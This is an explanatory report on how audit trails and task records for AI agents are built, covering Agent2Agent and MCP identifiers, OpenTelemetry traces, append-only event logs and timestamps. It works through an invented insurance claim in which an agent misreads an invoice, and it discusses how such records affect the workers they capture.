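# Audit trails for AI agents: how task records are built and used, and how they change the behaviour of the people recorded

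## What a task record is and who reads it

A task record is an organisation's lasting account of one piece of work it gave to an AI agent. It covers what someone asked for, what the agent did, and how the work ended. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that works on a task over several steps and can act through other software, for instance by searching a database, sending an email or making a payment. Engineers have logged running programs for decades, mostly to find faults. Logging matters more with agents because they take actions that somebody may later dispute, often while nobody is watching.

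Most of an agent's appeal is that nobody has to watch it work. An agent is more useful the fewer steps a person has to approve, but the less that person sees, the more everyone depends afterwards on what the surrounding software preserved. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) call this the reduced-supervision paradox in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. A clerk who does a job herself can usually explain later what she did. If she hands the job to an agent, she can explain what she asked for, but she needs the record for the rest as much as any outsider does.

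She is also in it. Her instructions, corrections, approvals and questions sit beside the agent's operations, usually in the same store.

### A claim for 420 euros

In an invented example, a claims handler at an insurance company asks an agent to settle a claim for water damage. The repair invoice is for 420 euros. The agent passes it to a second agent, which reads documents and returns an amount of 4,200 euros. The handler sees that figure on an approval screen and approves it. A third agent, which has access to the company's payment system, pays the claimant that amount.

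Twenty minutes earlier, in the same thread, the handler had asked the agent what the policy meant by "gradual damage". Anyone who knows the policy could tell from her wording that she had misunderstood the clause. Her question did not affect the amount. The agent answered, she carried on, and the software stored the question with everything else.

This case raises two questions. The first is whether someone who was not there, and has no reason to take anyone's word, can reconstruct how 420 became 4,200 and who let the payment through. The second is how keeping the record affects the handler, who now knows that her questions are in it. Technical work on agents concentrates on the first. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes tamper-evident records, leaves it to future field experiments to test whether the availability of an audit changes behaviour.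 But the two questions are hard to treat separately, because the details that would help an outsider are often the ones that expose the handler.

### Tasks, steps and traces

A task is one piece of work given to an agent, with a start, a changing state and an end. Agent2Agent, a protocol Google released in 2025 to let agents from different makers delegate work to each other, is built around tasks. Google Cloud's *Task*, a reference page for the protocol, calls the task the "core unit of action". Each task has a unique identifier, a current status, a history of messages and a place for results. A second identifier groups the tasks and messages in the same ongoing exchange.

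Settling the claim is a task, but it is less clear whether the handler's question about gradual damage belongs to that task. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, points out that an agent may answer a request that takes little work with a plain message and never create a task for it. The handler's question could then have no task of its own and still share the conversation's identifier with the claim. Someone reading only the claim's record would miss the question and would have to open the conversation to find it. A software designer decides how such questions are recorded, probably without thinking about the handler.

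A task consists of steps. A step is one recorded operation, such as a call to the AI model or a tool call, which is an agent's request to other software to do something like read a file or pay an account. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another proposal for tamper-evident records, also counts approvals and delegations as steps. That seems right for the claims case, where the payment depended on the handler's click as much as on any operation by a program. The same paper attributes harm to the sequence of steps rather than to any single step. The insurer lost money only because the misread invoice was followed by an approval and then a payment.

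Engineers store such sequences as traces. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for this kind of data, calls the record of a single operation, or step, a span. According to its *Observability primer*, a trace consists of all the spans that belong to one request. A root span covers the whole request, and the spans for the operations within it nest beneath it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes an agent as a model combined with reasoning, logic and access to outside information, so the model's text is only one of the things worth tracing. In the claims case, the request to settle would be the root, with the delegation to the document reader, the model call that read the invoice, the approval and the payment beneath it.

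A trace links each step to the step that started it, but *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) observes that it does not record what each step relied on. An investigator has to compare values to infer that the payments agent took its 4,200 from the document reader and not from a number the handler typed. The trace may also stop where work passes to another agent. Agent2Agent treats that agent as opaque, so the client sees the states a task passes through and its results, but not the tools, memory or internal plans behind them. If the insurer rents its document reader from another company, its own trace may show only an invoice going out and 4,200 coming back.

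### Debugging logs and audit trails

A log is a series of timestamped messages that a program emits as it runs. According to OpenTelemetry's primer, log messages need not belong to any particular request and usually lack context, such as where in the program a call came from. A developer who knows the program can often supply that context from memory, but other readers can't. The two invented examples below record the moment of the handler's approval, first in a few lines of a debugging log and then in one entry from an audit trail.

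```
DEBUGGING LOG
14:02:11 INFO  doc-reader: extraction finished (1840 ms)
14:03:05 INFO  approval received, resuming
14:03:06 INFO  payments: POST /transfers 201 Created

AUDIT TRAIL (one entry)
Time              12 May 2026, 14:03:05
Task              settle claim 7731
Event             approval of payment
Person            claims handler, signed in with own account
Shown to her      "Pay claimant 4,200 EUR"
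Invoice           available on screen, not opened
Source of amount  document-reading step, 14:02:11
Authority         may approve up to 5,000 EUR (rules, version 12)
Led to            transfer of 4,200 EUR, 14:03:06
```

A developer can tell from the log that the software worked, in the sense that nothing crashed and the bank's system accepted the transfer. The log contains no amount, person or rule. The audit entry contains all three, and also records that the handler never opened the invoice, which an auditor would very much want to know and the handler may well want left out.

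An audit trail is a record kept so that someone other than its maker can later establish what happened and who authorised it. The US standards agency NIST's glossary entry *audit trail* lists several official definitions. One requires only a record of who got into a system and what they did there, while the most demanding requires a chronological record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of events from beginning to result.

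A record can be long and still not be sufficient for the question at hand. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that notes a call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can recover what the call did. They also show that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the insurer requires approvers to open the invoice for any payment above 1,000 euros. If the software never stores whether the invoice was open, the correct finding is that the handler's compliance is undecidable, however many other lines the log contains.

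*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines audit more strictly, as the production of structured evidence for adjudication. It rejects the common practice of tagging an ordinary log stream for compliance, and requires audit records to share the same fields, be complete by design and reveal tampering. This is a reasonable specification for new systems but probably too strict as a definition, since courts and investigators work with whatever exists. A debugging log also becomes evidence when someone needs it, and differs in practice only in that nobody planned for that use.

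Existing practice leans towards debugging. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that agent logs commonly retain inputs, outputs, timing and the context of a run. Fewer approaches record the agent's reasoning or the permissions that governed its actions. These are mostly research systems, and commercial products may do better, but on this evidence the "Authority" line is one of the most likely to be missing from a real record of the claim.

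The survey also separates the structured part of an agent log, such as step types and the links between steps, from free text, which includes users' questions. The fullest form of that text is the transcript, which contains all of one run's messages, tool calls, results and any recorded reasoning. An investigator may need the transcript to see why an agent acted as it did. But the transcript also records the handler's confusion about gradual damage, and the insurer cannot keep the full conversation to examine the agent without also keeping what she wrote.

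### Watching now and reading later

A supervisor standing behind the handler would also have seen the question. She might have explained the clause, and both of them would probably have forgotten the exchange by the autumn. She might also have noticed the 4,200 and stopped the payment, which a record can't do once the payment has been made.

The handler knows who is standing behind her chair, but when she types a question she doesn't know who will read it later, or why. An engineer might open the thread in November to look for other misread invoices. A manager comparing handlers before a round of redundancies might equally search for questions about policy wording and find hers, with nothing to show her tone of voice or how busy she was that afternoon. The same data can feed a live dashboard and a permanent store, so an employer may well use one system both to watch handlers as they work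 and to search their records later.

Workplace researchers call this electronic performance monitoring. *EPM 20/20*, a review of that research, defines it as the use of technology to observe, record and analyse information that relates directly or indirectly to job performance. The word "indirectly" makes the definition wide enough to cover an insurer that records tasks only to check its AI agents, because those records also contain information about its handlers' performance.

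Self-monitoring here means watching and adjusting one's own conduct because someone may see it or recall it later. A handler is self-monitoring if she opens an invoice before approving it because she knows the software records whether she did, and her employer will welcome that. She is also self-monitoring if she stops asking the agent about clauses she does not understand and calls a friend in another department instead. Psychologists also use the word for a personality trait, roughly the degree to which a person habitually reads social situations and manages the impression she makes. This report uses it for a response to circumstances that anybody might show.

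In the 1990s, Philip Agre argued that organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it, and that people then begin to adapt their work to the tracking. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) extends his argument to records kept for accountability. Its survey of 100 practitioners found evidence of employees resisting such records.

### The readers

In Mark Bovens's model of accountability (*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, 2007), an actor must account for his or her conduct to a forum, such as a superior, an auditor or a court. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

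Publishing information does not amount to accountability for Bovens, because no particular forum has to examine it. Shi and DiFranzo apply this point to agents, arguing that a log can be evidence in an accountability procedure but is not the procedure itself. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described monitoring or traces, while only one clearly described a way for a person to challenge an action and have it reviewed. Another 28 described one in part. The overall pattern is clear, but the exact numbers deserve little weight because a single researcher did the main coding and the count covers what developers publish rather than what companies run.

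The claims record has at least five likely readers.

| Reader | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why did the software return 4,200? | The invoice as the agent received it, the model's output, the software version |
| Supervisor | Did the handler do her job properly, and does she need help? | The approval, what the screen showed, her other cases |
| Auditor | Did the payment follow the rules, and can I trust the evidence? | The approval limit, the rules in force that day, proof that nobody altered the entries |
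| Court | Who must answer for the loss? | The chain from request to payment, with the authority behind each link |
| The worker | What does this show about me, and can I explain it? | The same entries the others see, and a list of who has read them |

Actors face what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Forums want different information and apply different standards, so one can accept conduct that another rejects. An auditor needs the handler's name, but a developer doesn't. The handler's supervisor would be most interested in the question about gradual damage, though a lawyer might also want it, to argue that the insurer let untrained staff approve payments. Forums have a corresponding difficulty, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The handler approved the figure, but other people built the document reader, designed a screen that let her approve without opening the invoice,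 and set her limit at 5,000 euros.

The worker's place in the table is unusual because she must account for her actions and also has her own interest in reading the record. The entry that shows she did not open the invoice also shows that the screen displayed a wrong figure and prompted her to approve it. If only her supervisor can read the entry, the supervisor alone decides which of these facts to mention. Shi and DiFranzo would add the claimant as a reader, although he never dealt with the agent and may have spent the money. He needs to know which action concerned him, which organisation is responsible and how to get a mistake corrected, but he has no legitimate reason to read the rest of the thread.

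They doubt that one trace can serve all these people as it stands. The full version exposes private material, and a summary may leave out what someone needs in order to object. They suggest a separate view for each kind of reader, with every view tied to the same action identifier and source record. The developer could then study the misread invoice without seeing what the handler asked about gradual damage.

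## Giving tasks, conversations and steps identifiers

The insurer can give each reader a separate view of the claim only if it can find every entry that belongs to the claim. The chat software keeps the handler's messages, the tracing system keeps the model calls, and the payments agent keeps its own log. A program can join entries from these different stores if they contain the same identifier. Matching them by time may work when few payments are being approved, but not when forty handlers approve payments in the same minute.

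### Tasks and conversations in Agent2Agent

Ghumare dates Agent2Agent's current version, 1.0, to 12 March 2026. The protocol has fairly exact rules about which side creates an identifier and which side repeats it. The program that sends a request is the client, and the agent that receives it is the server. When the handler asks about gradual damage, her chat software is the client and the claims agent is the server.

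The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a server that opens a task to generate a unique task identifier and return it to the client. The client can't choose this identifier. The server may also generate a conversation identifier, which it must then include in its reply, even if the reply is a message with no task. The client includes one or both identifiers in its next message.

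| Identifiers on the message | What the server does |
|---|---|
| Neither | Treats it as new, and may start a conversation |
| Conversation only | Answers, or opens a new task, within that conversation |
| Task only | Continues the task and infers the conversation from it |
| Both | Continues the task, or rejects the message if the task belongs to another conversation |

The handler's approval belongs in the last row. The claims agent had paused the task to wait for her, and her click sent the approval back with both identifiers.

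One conversation can hold many tasks. A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, an explanatory page from 2025, gives the example of a trip to Helsinki. One task books the flight. When it finishes, two more start in parallel, one for a hotel and one for a snowmobile ride. A fourth adds a spa reservation to the hotel booking while the snowmobile task is still running. All four share a conversation identifier, so it can't show that the spa task depends on the hotel task. The client can name the earlier task in a separate field, which the specification recommends but doesn't require.

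A finished task can't restart. If the handler discovers the error the next morning and asks the agent to recover 3,780 euros, her request becomes a new task in the same conversation. The original record stays unchanged, as an auditor would want. But someone who opens only the original task will see a completed payment and no sign of the correction.

Version 1.0 also lets a client list all the tasks in a conversation. Before that, according to Ghumare, a client that lost its task identifiers also lost the work. The list contains only tasks, so the insurer needs its own store of messages to find a question that never became a task.

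### Traces, steps and parents

Agent2Agent's identifiers don't show which operation inside a task led to which. Tracing software records this by giving each step its own step identifier and a trace identifier shared by all the steps in the run. Every step except the first also carries the identifier of its parent, the step that started it. To rebuild the run, a program starts with the step that has no parent, finds every step whose parent is that first step, and repeats the search for each step it finds until there are no more.

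When a task runs across several programs, each request between them has to carry the identifiers. Tracing libraries usually put the trace identifier and the calling step's identifier in a web header called `traceparent`, which the World Wide Web Consortium standardised. The receiving program copies the trace identifier and records the calling step as the parent of its own step. If the header is lost, the receiving program starts a new trace.

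OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents standardise the labels on steps. An agent run has the operation name `invoke_agent`, a tool call `execute_tool` and a chat-style model call `chat`. Other fields hold a conversation identifier and the agent's identifier, name and version. The April 2026 text has no field for a task identifier, and none of its eight predefined operations is an approval by a person, so the insurer would have to invent labels for both. Ghumare advises developers to put Agent2Agent's task and conversation identifiers on their spans before they have many agents to maintain.

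The conversation field is easy to leave empty. Tracing software that follows OpenTelemetry should fill it in when the identifier is readily available, for example because the AI provider stores the conversation. If the insurer's own program manages the history, its developers have to add the identifier themselves. The program still runs if they forget, so they may not notice until somebody searches for a conversation and finds only part of it.

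The conventions still have the status "Development". OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the repository had no official release by 21 August. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in five successive versions, including a new name for the field that identifies the AI provider. OpenTelemetry also asks makers of older tracing software not to switch to the new names by default. This keeps existing dashboards working, but two products in the same company can then use different names for the same information, and queries have to include both.

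Even so, agent traces are becoming easier to obtain. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public beta that lets developers send OpenTelemetry traces of their Claude-based agents to the monitoring tools they already use.

### Tool calls that take a long time

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside software. Some tool calls take minutes or hours, and MCP introduced tasks for these in its November 2025 specification. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after both MCP and Agent2Agent, a new version of tasks arrived as an optional extension with the specification of 28 July 2026.

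Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension that lets a server reply to a tool call with a task identifier instead of a result. The client uses the identifier to check progress and collect the result later. The server generates the identifier and must store the task durably before it replies. If the tool needs an answer from a person partway through, the server attaches a key to that request and must not reuse the key within the task. This is useful for approvals because a stored answer can then refer to only one question.

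An MCP task contains little else that would help an investigator. It has a status, dates and an expiry time, after which the server may delete it. One worked example sets the expiry at one minute. The task has no field for a conversation, a parent step or a person, so the agent that made the call has to write the MCP identifier into its own step and copy the result before the server deletes it. An Agent2Agent task and an MCP task in the same piece of work have separate identifiers, and neither protocol links them automatically.

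### The claim as nine entries

In the table below, the insurer runs all three agents and collects their entries in one store. The identifiers are short to make them easy to read, but real ones are usually long random strings.

| Time | What happened | Conversation | Task | Trace | Step | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:43:02 | Handler asks about "gradual damage", agent answers | C1 | none | R1 | s1 | none |
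| 14:02:06 | Handler asks the agent to settle claim 7731 | C1 | T1 | R2 | s2 | none |
| 14:02:07 | Claims agent calls its model | C1 | T1 | R2 | s3 | s2 |
| 14:02:09 | Claims agent sends the invoice to the document reader | C1 | T1 | R2 | s4 | s2 |
| 14:02:11 | Document reader's model returns 4,200 | K4 | D9 | R2 | s5 | s4 |
| 14:03:05 | Handler approves the payment | C1 | T1 | R2 | s6 | s2 |
| 14:03:05 | Claims agent instructs the payments agent | C1 | T1 | R2 | s7 | s2 |
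| 14:03:06 | Payments agent transfers 4,200 euros | M2 | P3 | R2 | s8 | s7 |
| 14:03:07 | Claims agent reports that it has settled the claim | C1 | T1 | R2 | s9 | s2 |

The document reader and the payments agent are separate servers, so each has generated its own task and conversation identifiers. A search for task T1 finds six entries but misses the misread invoice and the transfer, the two things an auditor most needs. A search for conversation C1 also finds the handler's question but still misses both. Only the trace identifier passes from agent to agent.

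An auditor will probably start from the claim number, which the insurer has stored in an extra field on step s2. The query below uses that number to find the conversation, then finds every trace linked to the conversation and collects all the entries in those traces.

```sql
SELECT time, event, task, step, parent
FROM   entries
WHERE  trace IN (
         SELECT trace FROM entries
         WHERE  conversation IN (
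                  SELECT conversation FROM entries
                  WHERE  claim = '7731'))
ORDER BY time;
```

It returns all nine entries, and their parent identifiers give this tree:

```
Conversation C1
|-- s1  question about "gradual damage"
`-- s2  request to settle claim 7731
    |-- s3  claims agent's model call
    |-- s4  invoice sent to document reader
    |   `-- s5  4,200 returned
    |-- s6  handler's approval
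    |-- s7  instruction to payments agent
    |   `-- s8  transfer of 4,200 euros
    `-- s9  report to handler
```

A narrower query could use the claim number to look up only its trace, R2. It would return the payment and everything that led to it, but not the question about gradual damage. Whoever writes the standard query for auditors therefore decides whether they routinely see what the handler asked.

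However, the narrower query can miss steps when a task pauses and resumes. The handler's approval reached the claims agent as a new web request, 54 seconds after the document reader returned its figure. Tracing software normally starts a new trace for a new request unless the developers have saved the old trace identifier with the paused task. If they had not, the approval and the payment would be in a third trace, and a search that went only from the claim number to its trace would miss both. Storing the claim number on every step would prevent this.

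### Who generates the identifier

If the server assigns the identifier, the client doesn't have one until the reply arrives. TinyFish, a company that makes web agents, says that in the earlier version of MCP tasks, a client couldn't retry safely if the first response was lost, because it might create a duplicate. In the claims case, the duplicate could be a second payment of 4,200 euros, with its own valid task identifier and nothing to mark it as a repeat.

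The messaging-software company EMQX does it the other way round in its version of Agent2Agent for MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol. There the requester must generate the task identifier, as a random UUID, before it sends anything. EMQX acknowledges that this departs from the core specification. The requester can repeat a lost request under the same identifier, but uniqueness now depends on every client's code. Chance is not the danger. A random UUID has 122 random bits, so among a billion of them the probability that any two coincide is about

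$$\frac{(10^{9})^{2}}{2 \times 2^{122}} \approx 10^{-19}$$

If two tasks do share one, a program has almost certainly copied it.

A client using ordinary Agent2Agent can get some of the same protection from the message identifier, which the sender creates. The specification lets servers use it to detect duplicates but doesn't require them to. The software company Clix's implementation uses a separate key for this, and its server returns an error if a client reuses the key with different content. The insurer would do well to store its own message identifier before it sends a payment instruction and add the server's task identifier when the reply comes. An investigator looking for a lost reply could then check the stored instructions that have no task identifier.

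### Crossing to another company, and back to the claim

If the insurer rents the document reader from a supplier, task D9 and conversation K4 are the supplier's identifiers, and step s5 is in the supplier's store. The insurer has to write D9 into its own step s4, or it can't ask about that particular reading later. It can also send the supplier the trace header and put its own reference in the open metadata field of an Agent2Agent request. Since the supplier's internal steps stay hidden, the insurer needs a contract that requires the supplier to keep the reference and, in a dispute, to disclose the steps.

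The specification lets clients see only the tasks they have permission to see, even if they know a task's identifier. It also recommends that servers return the same "not found" error for a task that doesn't exist and a task the client may not see, because different answers would help an intruder find valid identifiers. An auditor who asks the supplier's server for D9 a year later may get that error and be unable to tell whether the supplier deleted the task or is refusing access.

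Putting the claim number in a separate field is better than using it as the conversation identifier, because claims and conversations don't match one to one. A claim can run through several conversations over some months, and a handler may deal with two claims in one conversation. The specification also advises clients not to make up conversation identifiers unless they know how the server will process them. If the insurer doesn't want a supplier to see claim numbers, it can send a random reference instead and keep a table linking each reference to its claim number.

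### The agent and the person behind it

OpenTelemetry's conventions have fields for the agent's identity and version, but none for the person it acts for. A team that fills in every standard field will therefore know which software made the transfer but may have no record of who delegated the work.

Agent2Agent's messages don't reliably identify who made a request. Each message has a role, either "user" or "agent", but "user" only means that the message came from the client. When the claims agent instructs the payments agent, it is the client, so the payments agent's record will show a message from a "user" that no person wrote. In 2025, version 0.2.1 of the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* left identity out of the messages and put it in the web headers that accompany them. A system built that way loses the caller's identity if it stores the messages but discards the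 headers. The headers may also identify only the account the claims agent runs under, which every handler in the department may share.

The insurer has to record the delegation itself. An entry for step s7 might look like this:

```
Step              s7, instruction to pay
Acting software   claims agent, version 3.2
On behalf of      claims handler, signed in with own account
Authorised by     approval at step s6
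Scope             one payment, 4,200 EUR, claim 7731
Passed to         payments agent, task P3
```

"On behalf of" and "Authorised by" are separate lines because they may refer to different people. If the payment had exceeded the handler's limit, a supervisor would have approved it, but the handler would still have been the person who asked for the work. The two names don't establish which of them is legally responsible, but anyone deciding that would need both.

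In a longer chain, every agent needs to make the same entry. Ghumare explains that an Agent2Agent agent that needs approval can pause its task and ask its client. If the client is also an agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up until it reaches a person. The answer comes back down the same way. Unless each agent records whose answer it was, the last agent's record will show only that the agent above it agreed. A credential obtained during one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages in the same task, so the record should link each approval to a particular action, not just to T1.

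### How the links break

An orphan step is one whose parent is missing from the record. If the insurer loses step s4, the document reader's step still points to it, and a program that draws the tree has nowhere to attach the misread invoice. A crash can cause this, and so can sampling, the common practice of keeping only some traces to save money, if one program keeps a step and another discards its parent. Orphans are easy to find by searching for parent identifiers that match no step in the same trace. A step with no parent identifier at all is harder to spot because it looks like the beginning of a separate run.

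Task identifiers usually get reused because a program doesn't clear the old one. Ghumare's sample client clears the task identifier as soon as the task ends. Without that line of code, the handler would send its next request under the finished task's identifier. A server that follows version 1.0 rejects such a message, which reveals the mistake. Conversation identifiers have no equivalent safeguard, because repeating one is the normal way to continue a conversation.

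Threads merge when the chat software keeps the same conversation identifier for as long as its window is open. A handler who settles six claims without closing the window produces one thread, and the wider query for claim 7731 also returns records of five other customers' claims. Merging can also affect the agent's work, because the specification lets an agent carry context from one task to the next within a conversation. Details of one claim could therefore influence how the agent handles the next.

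Threads split when a follow-up arrives without its conversation identifier and the server generates a new one. A server may also delete old conversations under its own rules, which it should document according to the specification. Products differ in how they handle the identifiers they receive. LangChain, which makes a widely used framework for building agents, matches Agent2Agent's conversation identifier to its own thread identifier but currently ignores a task identifier supplied by the client. A message meant to continue a particular task may therefore reach the right thread without being linked to that task.

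Such problems can build up without anyone in particular being at fault, as they have in Drupal, an open-source system for building websites. Its AI modules attach free-text labels to each step, and programs that display a trail have to recognise each label by its prefix. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a proposal on Drupal's issue tracker, lists four such prefixes and suggests a field for each.

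| Label begins with | What it identifies | Proposed field |
|---|---|---|
| `ai_assistant_thread_` | A conversation with the assistant | `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| `ai_agents_thread_` | A thread that an agent and its sub-agents share | `gen_ai.conversation.id`, if the label above is absent |
| `ai_agents_runner_` | One run of an agent | `gen_ai.agent.id` |
| `ai_agents_caller_runner_` | The run that called this one | `drupal.ai.caller_runner_id` |

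The proposal calls the prefixes "an undocumented convention with no owner". The data already contained everything needed to reconstruct a conversation, but every dashboard and debugging tool had to work out the grouping separately. A change merged on 2 July 2026 introduced a new prefix that no existing tool could read. The proposal would keep the old labels, add the standard fields beside them and document the whole scheme in one place.

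That would be a clear improvement, though two of the choices look risky. OpenTelemetry defines `gen_ai.agent.id` as the identifier of an agent, but Drupal would fill it with the identifier of a run, so anyone counting agents by that field would count the same agent once for each run. The rule for conversations could also split a thread if some steps in the same piece of work have the assistant's label and others have only the agents' label.

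The proposal leaves proper parent links for later because they would change the shape of the traces in existing dashboards. Until somebody adds them, a standard tracing tool can group a Drupal conversation but can't show a sub-agent's work beneath the agent that called it.

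## Recording each change of state

Identifiers let the insurer collect every entry for claim 7731. An investigator also needs to know the state of the claim at 14:03:05, when the handler approved the payment. Agent2Agent gives every task a state, such as "working" or "completed", but the protocol allows a server to discard each state when the next one begins.

### The states of a task

The A2A Project's specification defines eight states, plus a value for a task whose state is unknown. It also defines errors for some forbidden changes of state, such as cancelling a task that has already finished. The last column below follows from those definitions and rules.

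| State | Meaning | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The server has acknowledged the task | Any state below |
| Working | The agent is processing it | A pause or an ending |
| Input required | The agent needs more information | Working again, or an ending |
| Authorisation required | The agent needs a credential or an approval | Working again, or an ending |
| Completed | The agent finished successfully | Nothing |
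| Failed | The task ended with an error | Nothing |
| Cancelled | Someone stopped it before completion | Nothing |
| Rejected | The agent decided not to do it | Nothing |

A task does not have to pass through all the early states. In the specification's simplest example, a question about the weather, the first thing the client receives is a task already in the "completed" state.

The claims agent pauses task T1 in "authorisation required". The specification's short definition of that state mentions only authentication, but a later part applies it to any permission the agent lacks, including a person's approval before a destructive action. Ghumare warns that an agent must not treat entering the state as permission for any operation, so a record that shows T1 pausing and then resuming doesn't prove that anybody approved the payment.

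A task can be recorded as "completed" even if its result is wrong. T1 ends in that state because the agent finished, although the claimant received ten times the right amount. A request to cancel may not lead to the state "cancelled", because the server only attempts the cancellation and the task may finish first. If the handler had noticed the error and pressed cancel at 14:03:06, the task would still have ended as "completed", and the state alone would not show that she had tried to stop it.

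### What the task object leaves out

A task's history is easy to mistake for a list of its past states. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1.0, it contains only messages, while the status is a single value with an optional time. Someone who fetched T1 the next day might get this:

```
Task       T1
State      completed, 12 May 2026, 14:03:07
History    3 messages (request, approval question, approval)
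Result     claim 7731 settled
```

Nothing here shows that the task waited for most of a minute, or what it was waiting for. A reader might guess from the messages, but the server decides which messages to keep and may return fewer than the client asks for. Even the approval can be missing, because by default permissions reach an agent outside the protocol, and the agent may then continue without another message from the client. The insurer runs both the chat software and the claims agent, so it could have the handler's click sent as an ordinary message, but a rented agent's history might contain the question without the answer.

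Earlier versions of the protocol seemed to offer more. In version 0.2.1, an agent could use a flag called `stateTransitionHistory` to declare that it exposed the status changes of its tasks, though A2A Project already described the flag as a placeholder for a future feature. Version 1.0 drops it. According to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, the flag was misleading because no operation existed to store or retrieve such a history, though a later version may bring it back. Pydantic's *fasta2a*, the reference for a Python library that implements Agent2Agent, still lists the flag, and a developer who sees it there could easily assume that the server keeps the history.

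The insurer therefore has to save past states itself, from the update events that an agent sends. Ghumare explains that every change of state puts such an event on the task's stream, an open connection through which the client receives updates. Checking the server at intervals is less reliable, because a program that checked T1 at 14:02:10 and 14:03:10 would get "working" and then "completed", and miss the pause. Updates can also be lost when the connection drops, because on reconnecting the client first receives the task in its current state and may never get the updates it missed.

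The program that makes a change can record it most reliably. The claims agent can write the new state and the event in one database transaction, so neither is stored without the other. For a rented document reader, the insurer can save only the updates it receives.

### Overwriting and appending

Pydantic's library has a method that updates a task by changing its state and appending any new messages and results. A server built this way accumulates what people and agents wrote, but keeps only the current state of the task. This is enough to run the agent, but much less useful to someone who wants to judge a past decision by the handler.

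Suppose a handler approves a claim for 4,200 euros, and hours later a nightly check marks the amount as doubtful. If the insurer keeps one row per claim and overwrites its fields, the row now shows both the approval and the warning, and a manager could conclude that the handler ignored the warning. If the amount is corrected to 420 euros the next day, the same row would make it look as if she had approved the right sum.

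The alternative is an append-only list, to which programs can add events but in which they don't change or delete earlier ones. Engineers who build a whole system around such a list call the method event sourcing. AWS's *Event sourcing pattern* explains that a program can reconstruct the current state, or the state at any earlier point, by replaying the events in order. In symbols,

$$S_n = f(S_{n-1}, e_n)$$

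where $S_n$ is everything known about the claim after $n$ events, $e_n$ is the latest event, and $f$ is the fixed set of rules for what each kind of event changes. Replay starts from an empty claim, $S_0$. To find how things stood at a given moment, the program stops at the last event before it.

Microsoft's *event sourcing* warns that the pattern is complex, affects the whole architecture and constrains later design decisions. The insurer probably doesn't need the full pattern. It can keep its ordinary table for daily work and write an event list beside it, then recalculate the table from the events every night and compare the result with the table in use. A difference means that a program changed something without recording it, or recorded something that didn't happen. The insurer also has to keep the rules in $f$ for as long as it keeps the events. Version 1.0 of Agent2Agent renamed "completed"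 to `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`, so a replay program written today needs to recognise both names.

### What the handler could see

These are the events for the claim, with the state of T1 and the amounts after each one. The pause at 14:02:12 was not among the nine steps in the previous section because it is a change of state, not an operation.

| No. | Time | Event | State of T1 | Amount proposed | Amount paid |
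|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:06 | Handler asks the agent to settle the claim | Submitted | none | 0 |
| 2 | 14:02:07 | Claims agent starts | Working | none | 0 |
| 3 | 14:02:11 | Document reader returns 4,200 | Working | 4,200 | 0 |
| 4 | 14:02:12 | Screen shows "Pay claimant 4,200 EUR", with a link to the invoice | Authorisation required | 4,200 | 0 |
| 5 | 14:03:05 | Handler approves without opening the invoice | Working | 4,200 | 0 |
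| 6 | 14:03:05 | Claims agent instructs the payments agent | Working | 4,200 | 0 |
| 7 | 14:03:06 | Payments agent makes the transfer | Working | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| 8 | 14:03:07 | Claims agent reports that it has settled the claim | Completed | 4,200 | 4,200 |

An investigator can see the claim as the handler found it by applying only events 1 to 4. The screen showed one figure, 4,200 euros. The correct figure was only in the invoice, behind a link. There was no warning yet. The task waited 53 seconds for her, which was long enough to open the invoice, but the events don't record whether she spent that time looking at the screen.

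This works only because event 4 includes the text on the screen. If the software had stored only the amount, replay would show what the insurer's system contained at 14:03 but not what it displayed to her. Event 5 likewise records that she did not open the invoice. If the insurer relied instead on the absence of an "invoice opened" event, it would have to prove that its software always records one when an invoice is opened.

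### Time stamps and order

Events 5 and 6 have the same timestamp, and their order matters more than any other in the list. If the claims agent instructed the payments agent before the handler clicked, her approval did not authorise the payment. The specification recommends millisecond precision, which would usually show which event came first when both times come from one machine. A sequence number is more reliable if a single program numbers all of a task's events as they occur.

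Clocks on two machines rarely show exactly the same time. If the document reader's clock is four seconds slow, it stamps its result 14:02:07, two seconds before the claims agent sent it the invoice. Sorting the list by time then puts the result before the request. The parent identifiers from the previous section correct this error, because the reading step records which step started it. Another remedy is a logical clock, in which each program keeps a counter and sends its value with every message, and the receiver raises its own counter above the value it received. An effect always gets a higher number than its cause, although a higher number alone doesn't prove that one event caused another.

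The insurer should record two times for each event, one from the program where it happened and one from the store when it arrived. A steady difference between them points to a wrong clock, and a sudden one to a delayed delivery. Agent2Agent requires all times to be in UTC, the international reference time. If a handler in Germany approves a payment at 14:03:05 in May, the protocol's records show 12:03:05, and someone who combines them with a log in local time without converting will find a two-hour gap. Time stamps can also be missing, as investigators of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face found, and Agent2Agent makes the time of a status optional.

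### Retries and duplicates

An agent can also send updates to a web address that the client has registered. The specification requires the agent to attempt each delivery at least once and lets it retry, so the same update may arrive twice. The agent may also stop trying after repeated failures, in which case the update never arrives.

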